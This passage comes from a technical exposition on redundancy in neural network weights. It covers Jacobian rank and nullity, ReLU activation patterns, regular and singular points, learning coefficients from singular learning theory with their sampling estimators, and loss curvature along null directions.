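The nullity is at least p − nk because J has only nk rows, whether or not the network has symmetries. For example, if the digit classifier with 407,050 parameters used tanh neurons, it would typically have no null directions when tested on enough inputs. But a training set of 6,000 images, with ten outputs per image, gives J only 60,000 rows, so there are at least 347,050 linearly independent null directions. Each of them changes the output on some other input.

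If the rank equals nk, the rows are independent, and small weight changes can produce any pattern of output changes to first order. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out that the weight-space gradient Jᵀg is then zero only if g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, is zero, which for many losses happens only when the network fits the training data exactly.

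### Training set, data distribution and all inputs

The kernel on the training set contains the kernel on the distribution the training data came from, which contains the kernel on all possible inputs. The three can differ greatly in size. Suppose the seven-parameter network has one training input, x = 1, and the data distribution covers the interval from 0 to 2.

| Inputs | Rank | Nullity |
|---|---|---|
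| Training set: x = 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Data distribution: x between 0 and 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All real x | 5 | 2 |

A second training input would make the first two rows equal, but no amount of data from the distribution would make the second and third equal. For example, raising the second neuron's bias and lowering the output bias by the same small amount has no effect on the output for inputs between 0 and 2. At x = 6 the second neuron is inactive, so the change in its bias no longer offsets the lower output bias, and the output falls. The kernel on the data distribution includes this change, so it measures redundancy only for a network that will never be used on other inputs. Measuring the redundancy of the function itself requires the kernel on all inputs.

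Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured a gap of this kind in a network with 64 hidden neurons and 4,810 parameters that classifies small images of digits. They computed the singular values of J, each of which measures how much the output changes per unit step along one direction in weight space. When the network was randomly initialized, the last 597 singular values were far smaller than the rest on digits, compared with only the last 65 on images of white noise.

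Sixty-five of the null directions arise because the outputs in this experiment were log-probabilities, which do not change if all ten class scores rise by the same amount. Adding the same number to all ten output biases raises the scores equally, as does adding the same number to all ten outgoing weights of any one of the 64 hidden neurons, which makes 65 independent directions. The other 532 near-null directions on the digits are due to the images.

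Belrose and Scherlis also studied how a network's final weights depend on its initial weights. Along about 3,000 directions, which make up most of weight space, training left small changes in the initial weights almost unaltered. Moving the trained weights along these directions had virtually no effect on predictions for test images, but it did change the network's function on other inputs. On white noise, the effect was about as large as that of moving along other directions, and the difference between the two sets of directions also largely disappeared on digits with inverted colours.

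### Activation patterns determine the rank

For ReLU networks, the inputs affect the rank of J mainly through the neurons they activate. An activation pattern records whether each hidden neuron is active for each chosen input. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves that, for fixed inputs, this pattern determines the rank of J at almost every parameter vector.

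Within a region of weight space where the activation pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes its input through at every point or gives zero at every point. The outputs are then polynomials in the parameters, and so are the determinants of the square submatrices of the Jacobian J. A polynomial that is not identically zero is zero only on a set of zero volume. So at almost every point of the region, the rank of J is the size of the largest square submatrix whose determinant is not identically zero.

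Bona-Pellissier and colleagues illustrate this with a one-neuron network, f(x) = r·ReLU(ax + b) + q, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The neuron switches at most once along the line, so six patterns are possible. With r nonzero, typical weights give these ranks:

| Inputs at which the neuron is active | Rank | Nullity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Only 0, or only 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
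| All three | 2 | 2 |

The rank is highest when two of the three inputs fall on the sloping side of the bend, where the neuron is active, and the third falls on the other side. The rank is lower when the neuron is active at all three, because the network then acts as a straight line on these inputs, and a line has only a slope and a height.

The result extends from fixed inputs to inputs that one is free to choose. If one parameter vector can produce every pattern that another can, then the largest rank available to it is, outside a set of zero volume, at least as high. (Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use a version of functional dimension that leaves out inputs lying exactly on a boundary between patterns.)

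### How many random inputs are enough?

To find the largest rank at a given θ, one could search for good inputs, but random ones work too. Let n* be the smallest number of inputs that can reach the largest rank, r*. Each input adds at most k to the rank, so n* is at least r*/k, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that it is at most r*. Draw n inputs independently from a distribution with positive density everywhere, and let π be the probability of the least likely activation pattern for a single input. Then, if n ≥ 2n*/π,

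probability that the rank of J is below r* ≤ 4/(nπ).

The proof starts from n* inputs that reach the largest rank and lists their patterns. A search then goes through the random inputs in order, first for one with the first pattern on the list, then for a later one with the second pattern, and so on. Each random input has the pattern being searched for with probability at least π. If the search finds every pattern on the list, the sample has rank r* with probability 1. The number of successes in n trials with success probability π has mean nπ and variance at most nπ. By Chebyshev's inequality, it falls below half its mean with probability at most 4/(nπ), and the condition on n ensures that half the mean is at least n*.

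In the seven-parameter network, r* and n* are both 5. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 3.25 and standard deviation 1, the least likely pattern has probability 0.227, so the bound applies to samples of at least 45 inputs. At 45 inputs, the bound on the chance of failure is 39%, but the true chance is about 1 in 50,000, because the sample fails only if it almost entirely misses one of the three regions. The theorem guarantees that random sampling eventually works, but it can require far more inputs than necessary.

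### Ranks of networks trained on MNIST

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained classifiers on 6,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of width w and 10 outputs. The researchers then computed the rank of J on three sets of inputs: the training images, 20,000 test images, and 20,000 or 40,000 vectors of Gaussian noise. With w = 30, a network has 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden neurons, so the rank of J is at most p − H = 25,630.

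(This maximum applies to the ten class scores. The paper's definition of the outputs includes a softmax, which ignores a common shift of the scores and would lower the maximum by another 31. Since some measured ranks equal 25,630, the researchers presumably differentiated the scores.)

The sampling theorem gives no guarantee here because it would require more than five trillion inputs. In 784 dimensions, 30 first-layer neurons with linearly independent weights can produce all 2³⁰ patterns, so π is below one in a billion, and n* is at least 2,563 when r* is 25,630. A sample that reaches rank 25,630 doesn't need the guarantee, because no sample can have a higher rank. If a sample has a lower rank, the largest possible rank may be below 25,630, or the sample may have missed the right patterns.

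In one experiment, the researchers increased the width w from 1 to 85, and with it the number of parameters from 809 to 82,205. After training, the rank on Gaussian noise was nearly always at its maximum. The ranks on training and test images were lower. Up to w = 25 these two ranks were nearly equal, which suggests that more MNIST images would not have raised them. The lower rank at these widths therefore comes from the data distribution and not just from the training sample.

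The number of outputs cannot explain it either, since 6,000 images with ten outputs each give J 60,000 rows, far more than the 21,185 parameters at w = 25. Part of the explanation must be that some pixels near the edge of the image are black in every MNIST digit. Each such pixel multiplies its w outgoing weights by zero, so the w columns of J for those weights are all zeros. Gaussian noise varies at every pixel, so it produces no such columns.

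For wider networks, the rank on the training images fell below the rank on the test images, and both grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues attribute this to training. But from w = 65 on, the maximum rank exceeds 60,000, so the rank on the training images could not have reached it with any weights. The test images give 200,000 rows, so they avoid this limit and are better evidence.

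### What happens to the rank during training?

Following a single network gives the clearest evidence that training affects the rank, because the images stay fixed. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained a network with w = 30 for 3,000 passes through the data. The rank on the training images fell throughout, even though the network classified all of them correctly from pass 120 onward. The rank on the test images fell more slowly. The rank on Gaussian noise also fell, from 25,630 to 24,769, which was unusual among their runs. For comparison, a single first-layer neuron that never became active would lower the rank by 814.

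They call this tendency geometry-induced implicit regularization. The output patterns that the architecture can produce on the training images form a set. Low-rank regions of weight space produce low-dimensional pieces of this set, and the researchers suggest that these pieces tend to lie on its outer edge. If the target outputs lie outside the set, the closest achievable outputs are on the edge, so minimizing the loss leads to low-rank parameters. They support this account with a schematic drawing and the experiments, but they don't prove it.

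In one of two further experiments that changed the data, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the training and test images and trained a new network with w = 30 at each noise level. Every network fitted its training set perfectly. As the noise increased, the rank on the training images rose almost to its maximum. The rank on the test images got close to the maximum at lower noise levels than the rank on the training images did. The noise changed both the inputs to J and the weights that training reached, so this experiment does not separate their effects on the rank.

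In the other experiment, the images stayed the same and up to 4,500 of the 6,000 training labels were randomized. J does not depend directly on the labels, so they can affect its rank only through the weights. With w = 30, the ranks on training and test images rose as the number of random labels went from 0 to 500 and then stayed fairly stable, while the test error rose from 8% to 73%. With w = 50 and w = 60, the rise in rank was clearer, especially on the training images.

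The inputs also seem to matter more than the labels in the experiments by Belrose and Scherlis. The directions that training left almost unchanged were similar for true and shuffled labels, and across different random starting points. Training on white noise instead of digits left hardly any such directions. Their main networks were even smaller than those of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues. Belrose and Scherlis also found mostly unchanged directions in a network with 61,706 parameters, but did not test how those directions affect its outputs. None of these results shows how large the null spaces of today's much bigger networks are.

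### Does discarding information enlarge the kernel?

In the AI Alignment Forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar (2022) proposes a mechanism that would make some training inputs redundant. He considers networks with one output and more parameters than training inputs. For each input, the parameter vectors that give a particular output form a surface, and the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is perpendicular to that surface. Each new input normally removes one dimension from the set of weight changes that preserve all the outputs, but it removes none if its gradient is a linear combination of the earlier inputs' gradients.

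According to Hebbar, such dependence usually arises because the network discards information that distinguishes the inputs. Suppose that m inputs produce identical activations at some layer. Everything after that layer is then the same for all of them, so their gradients agree in every later weight and can differ only in the earlier ones. If there are P earlier parameters, the m gradients span at most P + 1 dimensions, so they must be dependent when m is larger than that. (Hebbar's own condition is that m exceeds P. It is correct for ReLU networks, where scaling the layer's incoming weights and biases together removes one more dimension.)

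A network with two inputs and one hidden neuron shows the mechanism at work:

f(x₁, x₂) = r·ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b) + q, with a₁ = a₂ = 1, b = 0, r = 2 and q = 1.

The neuron computes the sum of the inputs, so it discards any difference between points with the same sum.

| Input | Activation | a₁ | a₂ | b | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
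| (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) have identical first-layer activations, so their gradients agree in the entries for the output-layer parameters r and q. The gradients are still independent because they differ in the entries for a₁ and a₂. The third input, (3, 0), does not raise the rank, because its gradient is twice the second minus the first. Any other input whose coordinates sum to 3 would also leave the rank unchanged. The neuron is inactive at the last two inputs, which removes the differences in the earlier weights as well, so their gradients are equal. Hebbar notes that ReLUs strengthen the effect in this way. The five inputs give a rank of 3. Replacing (3, 0) with (1, 1), whose activation is 2, would raise the rank to 4, the maximum for this architecture.

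A commenter on Hebbar's post, carboniferous_umbraculum, objected that the argument comes close to restating what low rank means. If "information loss" means that a function cannot distinguish some points, then the function is constant along some directions, so its derivative in those directions is zero. The commenter also questioned the claim that low rank indicates information loss, since Hebbar had argued only that information loss leads to low rank. Hebbar replied that by "indicates" he meant a strong suggestion, not a logical implication, and asked for plausible mechanisms that produce low rank without information loss.

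The one-neuron network on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 provides such a mechanism. When the neuron is active at all three inputs, its activations are b, a + b and 2a + b. If a is not zero, these are all different, so the network discards nothing. The three gradients are still dependent, because the output is a straight-line function of the input. Equal activations are therefore not necessary for dependent gradients, and the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) show that they are not sufficient. So Hebbar's argument does more than restate low rank if "information loss" means equal activations at a layer, which one can check without computing gradients.

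The argument is consistent with the random-label experiments. To fit random labels, a network must separate images of the same digit that it could otherwise treat alike, and the ranks did rise. But Bona-Pellissier and colleagues did not compare the hidden activations of different images, so this explanation remains untested.

Hebbar also expected training to favour solutions with more null directions, because they should attract a larger region of weight space. In his experiments on networks with about 20 parameters and 4 training inputs, however, the number of null directions was a poor predictor of which solution training found. Solutions with dependent gradients even became less common as he added parameters. The rank did fall during training in the MNIST network with w = 30, but that network had more than twice as many training outputs as parameters. Hebbar's networks had about five times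 as many parameters as outputs.

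## Does every null direction lead to another network with the same outputs?

Moving in a straight line along a null vector usually changes the outputs eventually. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x) at (2, 3), a step of t times the null vector (2, −3) multiplies the output by 1 − t². From this point, a curved path that starts in the same direction can stay on the fibre and keep the outputs the same. At some other points no such path exists, and following the null vector leads only to networks with different outputs.

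### When a null vector extends to a curve

To see what bending can achieve, add a second-order term t²u to the path. The product of the two weights becomes

(2 + 2t + u₁t²)(3 − 3t + u₂t²) = 6 + (3u₁ + 2u₂ − 6)t² + terms of order t³.

Choosing u = (2, 0) removes the t² term. Repeating this at every order gives the curve (2/(1 − t), 3(1 − t)), along which the product is exactly 6. The correction works because the Jacobian for x = 1 maps u to 3u₁ + 2u₂, which can take any value. In general, a correction can cancel a second-order change in the outputs only if that change is one that J can produce.

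By the constant rank theorem, the correction succeeds at every order if the outputs are smooth in the parameters and J has the same rank r at every parameter vector near θ, which makes θ a regular point. Near θ, the fibre is then a smooth surface of dimension p − r, the nullity of J, and its tangent space at θ is the kernel of J. Every null vector is therefore the starting velocity of a curve along which the outputs stay fixed.

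The proof shows where the condition enters:

1. Choose r outputs whose gradients are independent at θ. By the implicit function theorem, the parameter vectors near θ that keep these r outputs fixed form a smooth surface of dimension p − r.
2. The r gradients stay independent near θ, and they are perpendicular to the surface at each of its points.
3. Since the rank is still r at those points, the gradient of any other output is a linear combination of the r chosen gradients, so it is perpendicular to the surface too.
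4. The other outputs therefore do not change along the surface, which makes it the fibre.

If the rank rose to r + 1 somewhere on the surface, the third step would fail there, and some other output could change.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues apply the theorem to ReLU networks. For any fixed set of inputs, the parameter vectors where the rank is not locally constant lie in a closed set of zero volume. At almost every θ, therefore, every null direction leads to another network with the same outputs on those inputs. One can sometimes confirm that the rank is constant near a particular θ. A sufficiently small change to θ cannot lower the rank, so if the rank already has its highest possible value, such as nk or p − H, it is constant nearby.

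### From the tested inputs to the whole function

A curve that preserves the outputs on some inputs may still change the outputs on others. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, distinguishes four properties that people sometimes conflate as "symmetry". The last three involve a vector field X, which assigns a direction X(θ) to each parameter vector θ in some region.

| Property | Condition | What the step from the previous row requires |
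|---|---|---|
| Null vector | J(θ)v = 0 at one point θ | – |
| Null vector field | J(θ)X(θ) = 0 throughout a region | Constant rank near the point is enough |
| Symmetry on the data | Moving along X keeps the outputs on the data fixed | Nothing more |
| Symmetry of the function | Moving along X keeps the output fixed at almost every input from the data distribution | The data must reveal every change to the function |

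If the Jacobian has constant rank, its kernel varies smoothly from point to point, so projecting v onto the kernel at each point gives the field required in the second row. The third row follows by integrating along the path, since the outputs' rate of change is zero at every point on it.

The step in the fourth row raises the second neuron's bias in the seven-parameter network and lowers the output bias by the same amount. However large that amount is, the outputs for inputs between 0 and 2 stay exactly the same, so the step is a symmetry on any data from that interval. But it lowers the output at x = 6.

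*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) defines such data-dependent symmetries in general, allowing the group action to differ between batches of data. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses the strictest definition, which requires the function to stay the same over the entire input domain. Kim's fourth property is slightly weaker because it ignores inputs that the data distribution never produces.

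If the outputs are linear in the parameters, J is the same at all parameter values, so moving any distance in a straight line along a null vector leaves the outputs on the data exactly unchanged. Kim tested such a model with 60 parameters and 8 training inputs. Of its 52 null directions, 40 also left the output unchanged on every input from the distribution, while the other 12 changed it on inputs outside the training set.

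Kim also computed J for a nonlinear network that adds two numbers modulo 17. It had 6,528 parameters, 128 hidden neurons with a quadratic activation, and 158 training pairs with 17 outputs each. J had rank 2,686, the highest possible because it equals the number of training outputs. The constant rank theorem therefore applies, and all 3,842 independent null directions extend to curves that preserve every training output. But many null directions change the function on other inputs. On 120 pairs that the network had not seen, moving within the null space could produce any pattern of first-order changes in the 2,040 outputs. At most 1,802 independent null directions therefore leave those outputs unchanged too.

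The same experiment, a single run, suggests that the null space rotated considerably during training. Kim computed the null space at step 2,000, after the network had fitted the training data, and kept it as a fixed reference. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, should then have been the main force moving the network through the null space. The excess test loss shrank at about three quarters of the predicted rate, but the component of the weights in the fixed null space shrank several times more slowly than the loss. Kim attributes the difference to rotation of the Jacobian.

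The constant rank theorem doesn't limit how far the null space can rotate as the parameters change. Kim bounds this rotation using the smallest nonzero singular value σ of J and a constant L that limits how fast J changes with the parameters. After a move of length d, the projection onto the null space has changed by at most 2Ld/σ. If J has near-null directions, σ is small and the bound is weak, so a null vector computed at one point may be a poor approximation to the null directions a short distance away.

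### Where the kernel is larger than the fibre

A point is singular if the rank of J is higher at parameter vectors arbitrarily close by. The standard example is the linear network

f(x) = w₁w₂x,

whose Jacobian at a single input is (w₂x, w₁x). At the origin J = 0, so the kernel is the whole plane. The fibre consists of the points where w₁w₂ = 0, which are the two coordinate axes. Moving in the direction (1, 1) gives the output t²x, which differs from zero at second order.

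Even a curved path can keep the outputs fixed only if its velocity at the origin lies along one of the axes. If that velocity is (v₁, v₂), the product of the weights is v₁v₂t² plus terms of order t³ and higher, and second-order corrections to the path affect only those higher-order terms, so v₁ or v₂ must be zero. The outputs stay fixed along each axis but not along the sum of the two axis directions, so the directions that lead to equivalent networks do not form a linear space. Every other point on the axes is regular. At (1, 0), for instance, J = (0, x), and the kernel is the direction of the axis itself.

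Forcing the two weights to be equal gives a starker example, f(x) = w²x. The derivative with respect to w is 2wx, so at w = 0 the kernel is the whole line. But the fibre is the single point w = 0, so no other network along this null direction has the same outputs.

Singular points also occur in ordinary ReLU networks. One example is a duplicated pair of neurons with m inputs each, whose outgoing weights are nonzero and do not cancel. Tested on all possible inputs, this pair has m + 3 null directions, while a typical pair nearby has two. To preserve the function exactly, the two neurons must keep switching on at the same boundary and keep the same combined slope. The fibre therefore has only three dimensions, which come from rescaling each neuron and transferring outgoing weight between them. The other m null directions move the two boundaries apart, which changes the output at the inputs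 between them.

For the same weights, the answer can be different when outputs are compared only on a finite set of inputs. If none of the inputs lies on the shared boundary, separating the boundaries by a small enough amount affects none of them, and all m + 3 null directions extend to curves. The duplicated pair is then a regular point for the finite set, even though it is singular for the function.

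Singular points with zero volume matter little if training never comes near them. Gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, cannot reach some of them from typical starting weights. In the network w₁w₂x, it keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts at (2, 1), where the difference is 3, cannot reach the origin, where it is 0. In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) use the corresponding law for each hidden neuron, which keeps the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights constant. This confines training to a surface. They prove that the singular points of the surface are networks with a disconnected part, and that gradient flow does not reach them from typical starting weights.

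These are singularities of the surface, not of J, although the origin in the two-weight example is a singularity of both. Some common changes to training also remove the protection. Weight decay shrinks w₁² − w₂² towards zero, and in experiments by Nurisso and colleagues, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights drove networks towards disconnected configurations. A network can also behave much as it would at a singular point when it is only close to one.

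### Counting redundancy by volume

At a singular point, the nullity overstates the freedom to change the weights. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of statistical models developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures this freedom by volume instead. Let L be a loss that is zero at θ and nowhere negative nearby, such as the mean squared difference from the outputs at θ. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter vectors near θ with loss below ε. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the learning coefficient as

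λ = the limit, as ε → 0, of ε · d(log V(ε))/dε.

The learning coefficient λ is the slope of log V against log ε. If V is proportional to ε^λ, dividing ε by 100 divides the volume V by 100^λ. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby parameter vectors give almost the same outputs. When λ describes the region around one point rather than all of weight space, it is called the local learning coefficient.

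At a regular point θ, the learning coefficient λ of the squared output difference is half the rank r of J. The constant rank theorem gives smooth coordinates near θ in which the loss is u₁² + … + uᵣ², up to constant factors that do not affect λ, and the remaining p − r coordinates have no effect. Ignoring those factors, the region with loss below ε is a ball of radius √ε in r dimensions, extended over a fixed range in the others. Its volume is proportional to ε^(r/2), so λ = r/2, half the number of coordinates that affect the loss.

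At every point, λ is at least half the rank of J. If J has rank r, then r of the outputs have independent gradients and can serve as r of the coordinates near θ. When the loss is below ε, each of these outputs is within a constant times √ε of its original value, so V(ε) is at most a constant times ε^(r/2). If the fibre near θ contains a smooth surface of dimension d, then every point within a small multiple of √ε of that surface has loss below ε, which gives the upper bound λ ≤ (p − d)/2. The two bounds are equal at regular points, where d is the nullity, p − r.

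Three small examples, each at the origin and with the single input x = 1, show what happens when they do not meet.

| Output | Loss | Volume with loss below ε | λ | Rank of J | p − dimension of fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| w² | w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| w₁w₂ | w₁²w₂² | 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

For w⁴, the loss stays below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/4), which is a much wider interval than |w| < √ε when ε is small. The parameter counts as half a parameter (2λ = 1/2), compared with zero if we use the rank and one if we use the dimension of the fibre.

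For w₁²w₂², the last row gives the area of the cross-shaped region around the two axes where |w₁w₂| < √ε, within the square |w₁|, |w₂| ≤ 1. In the limit, this area shrinks with the same power of ε as the area of a strip around a single line, so 2λ = 1. The extra area near the crossing adds only a logarithmic factor, but this makes the slope approach its limit of 0.5 slowly. The slope is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸.

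Suppose a change of coordinates turns the loss into a product of powers u₁^k₁·u₂^k₂·… and multiplies volumes by a factor proportional to u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂·…. In general, λ is then the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. The losses w², w⁴ and w₁²w₂² are already products of powers, so every hᵢ is 0 and λ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. For w₁² + w₂², polar coordinates turn the loss into the square of the radius and multiply areas by the radius, so λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

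Suitable coordinates always exist for analytic losses, but they are hard to find. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two parameters. They apply it to networks with polynomial activations and repeated weights, and find that λ can fall as layers are added.

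Statisticians want λ because it corrects the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models. The criterion penalizes a model with p parameters by (p/2)·log N, where N is the number of data points. Its derivation assumes that different parameters give different models and that the loss is quadratic in every direction. These assumptions don't both hold for a singular model, and the correct penalty is then λ·log N, so 2λ replaces p.

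*Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) analyses the query and key matrices Q and K of an attention head that learns to imitate another head. It assumes that any change in the product QᵀK changes the head's output on some input. If both matrices have full rank h, the kernel contains only the h² independent directions that lead to other matrices with the same product, and λ = (2Dh − h²)/2. For D = 768 and h = 64, there are 98,304 query and key weights and 4,096 such directions, so 2λ = 94,208.

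If Q, K and their product all have rank 32, the rank of J falls to 48,128, according to a formula from Varadarajan and colleagues. That leaves 50,176 null directions, of which 3,072 come from the equivalent choices of Q and K. In the other 47,104, the weights enter through a product of two matrices that are both zero at this point, as in w₁w₂ at the origin. The loss is fourth-order in these directions, so each adds at most 1/4 to λ, and 2λ lies between 48,128 and 71,680. The head therefore has less redundancy than the size of its null space would imply, but more than a full-rank head.

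Discrete symmetries do not affect any of these figures. Varadarajan and colleagues note that a finite group maps a parameter vector to only finitely many others. This can multiply the volume by a constant, but it cannot change the rate at which it shrinks.

### Bushnaq and colleagues' effective parameter count

Singular learning theory is normally applied to the training loss in the limit of infinite data. Bushnaq and colleagues adapt it to a question about a particular trained network: how many parameters does its behaviour on a dataset really use? They replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which compares the outputs at θ with those of the trained network at θ*:

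L_B(θ) = (1/n)·Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖², summed over the n inputs in the dataset.

The behavioural loss is zero exactly when the two networks agree on every input in the dataset. Two networks that make different errors cannot both have zero behavioural loss, even if their training losses are equal. Since θ* always minimizes L_B, the method does not require training to have converged. The matrix of second derivatives of L_B at θ* is proportional to JᵀJ, so the bounds from the previous section apply.

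The second change is to stop short of the limit ε → 0. A trained network matches any simple description of its behaviour only approximately, and Bushnaq and colleagues want to treat networks that differ by a small amount of noise as the same. They therefore measure the slope at a chosen ε and define the effective parameter count as

N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), where λ_B(ε) = ε · d(log V(ε))/dε for the behavioural loss.

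The paper's example is a single parameter with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If w is much larger than c, the quartic term dominates and the parameter counts as about one half. If w is much smaller than c, the quadratic term dominates and it counts as one. The terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. The paper puts the change at about c^(1/4), which appears to be a mistake. With c = 0.1, the effective count is 0.52 at ε = 0.01, 0.67 at ε = 0.0002 and 0.99 at ε = 0.000001, while the rank of J stays at 1.

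This makes N_eff sensitive to nearby singular points, unlike λ in the limit. But N_eff also depends on ε, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the choice of ε as an open problem. For several networks trained on the same task from different random starts, they suggest a value of ε comparable to the variation between the networks.

The paper also identifies structures inside a network that lower the count, but only some of them give more than first-order freedom. Suppose the activations in one layer satisfy the same linear relation on every input in the dataset. Adding any multiple of the relation's coefficients to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer then leaves that neuron's input unchanged. Each relation therefore gives one free direction per neuron in the next layer, and the weights can move any distance in a straight line along these directions. If the relation holds only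 approximately, to within about √ε, the directions still count as free at scale ε.

A dependence on the output side gives a weaker guarantee that the outputs stay the same. If changing a layer's signals in a certain direction has no first-order effect on the outputs, then weight changes that push the signals in that direction lie in the kernel. But the later layers may still respond at second order. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such null directions may not be real degrees of freedom.

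When several ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs in the dataset, their weights can also be changed without changing the network's outputs on that dataset. Like the always-active neurons in Grillo and Montúfar's construction, these neurons act as a linear layer on the data, so a group of s of them normally has s² free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect such exact matches to be rare in real networks, which is another reason to work at a finite ε.

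### Estimates of λ in trained networks

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. The usual estimator, as given in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), a study of transformer language models, is

λ̂ = nβ·(average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)).

The samples come from a distribution around the trained weights w* with density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). Here n is the number of data points, β sets how strongly high loss lowers the density, and γ keeps the samples close to w*.

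We can see why this gives λ by measuring L from its value at w* and ignoring γ. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the share of samples with loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε). The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

The term with γ changes the result in a way that matters for near-null directions. In a direction where the loss is hw²/2, the estimator counts

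½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

This is close to 1/2 if the curvature h is much larger than γ/(nβ), and close to 0 if it is much smaller. Which directions count as redundant therefore depends partly on the sampler's settings. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), raising nβ keeps the samples local and reduces bias, but the sampler then moves less and its estimates become noisier. If nβ is too small, the samples may escape into the region around a different solution.

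*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports five runs at each of three stages in the training of a small transformer, with a standard deviation below 5% of the mean. Close agreement between runs is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a sampler that barely leaves w* would also give consistent results, and this study used a large γ of 10,000.

Networks with a known λ provide a better test. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which theory gives λ exactly. Samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter came closest to the exact values. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose also calibrating samplers against their exact values for two-parameter models. They note that no theorem guarantees that the standard sampler converges, and that its convergence is hard to measure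 when λ is unknown. Even perfect sampling would underestimate λ for w₁²w₂², because the slope for this function stays below the true value of 1/2 at every finite ε.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) identifies another source of error. Some estimators use the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average, and evaluating each loss on a small batch of data adds noise that inflates this variance.

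Researchers can guard against some of these problems with extra computation. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) tries 25 combinations of sampler settings for each task and accepts a combination only if four independent runs agree and each contains enough nearly independent samples. Each estimate then takes 4,400 sampling steps. These checks can detect a sampler that has not settled, but a sampler that passes them may still have settled on the wrong value.

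The estimator also assumes that w* minimizes the loss. For this reason, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) interprets λ̂ only in the neighbourhood of a local minimum. Away from a minimum, some samples may have a lower loss than L(w*), and the estimate can even be negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative estimate as a sign that training stopped before reaching a minimum. With the behavioural loss L_B, the estimate cannot be negative, because L_B is zero at the trained weights and never lower elsewhere.

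## When is a null direction of the Jacobian a flat direction of the loss?

The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues compares a network's outputs with those of the trained network, so its curvature at the trained weights depends only on J. A training loss compares the outputs with targets that the network may not match. This mismatch can add curvature along a null direction, even though the outputs stay the same to first order.

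### The two parts of the curvature

Write the training loss as L(θ) = ℓ(F(θ)), where F(θ) lists the nk outputs on the training inputs and ℓ scores them against the targets. As before, the gradient is

∇L = Jᵀg,

where g is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the outputs. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Both J and g depend on θ, so there are two terms:

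∇²L = JᵀHJ + Σᵢ gᵢ∇²Fᵢ, summed over the nk outputs.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the second contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. For the squared error ½‖F − y‖² with targets y, H is the identity and each gᵢ is a residual, the output minus its target.

The curvature of the loss along a direction v is vᵀ∇²Lv. If Jv = 0, the first term contributes nothing, which leaves

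vᵀ∇²Lv = Σᵢ gᵢ·(vᵀ∇²Fᵢv).

If the network fits every target exactly, all the residuals are zero and the Hessian ∇²L equals JᵀJ, which has the same null space as J. The Hessian of any other loss also has the same null space as J wherever g is zero and H is positive definite, because vᵀJᵀHJv is then positive whenever Jv is not zero.

### An example with two weights

Consider the loss

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²,

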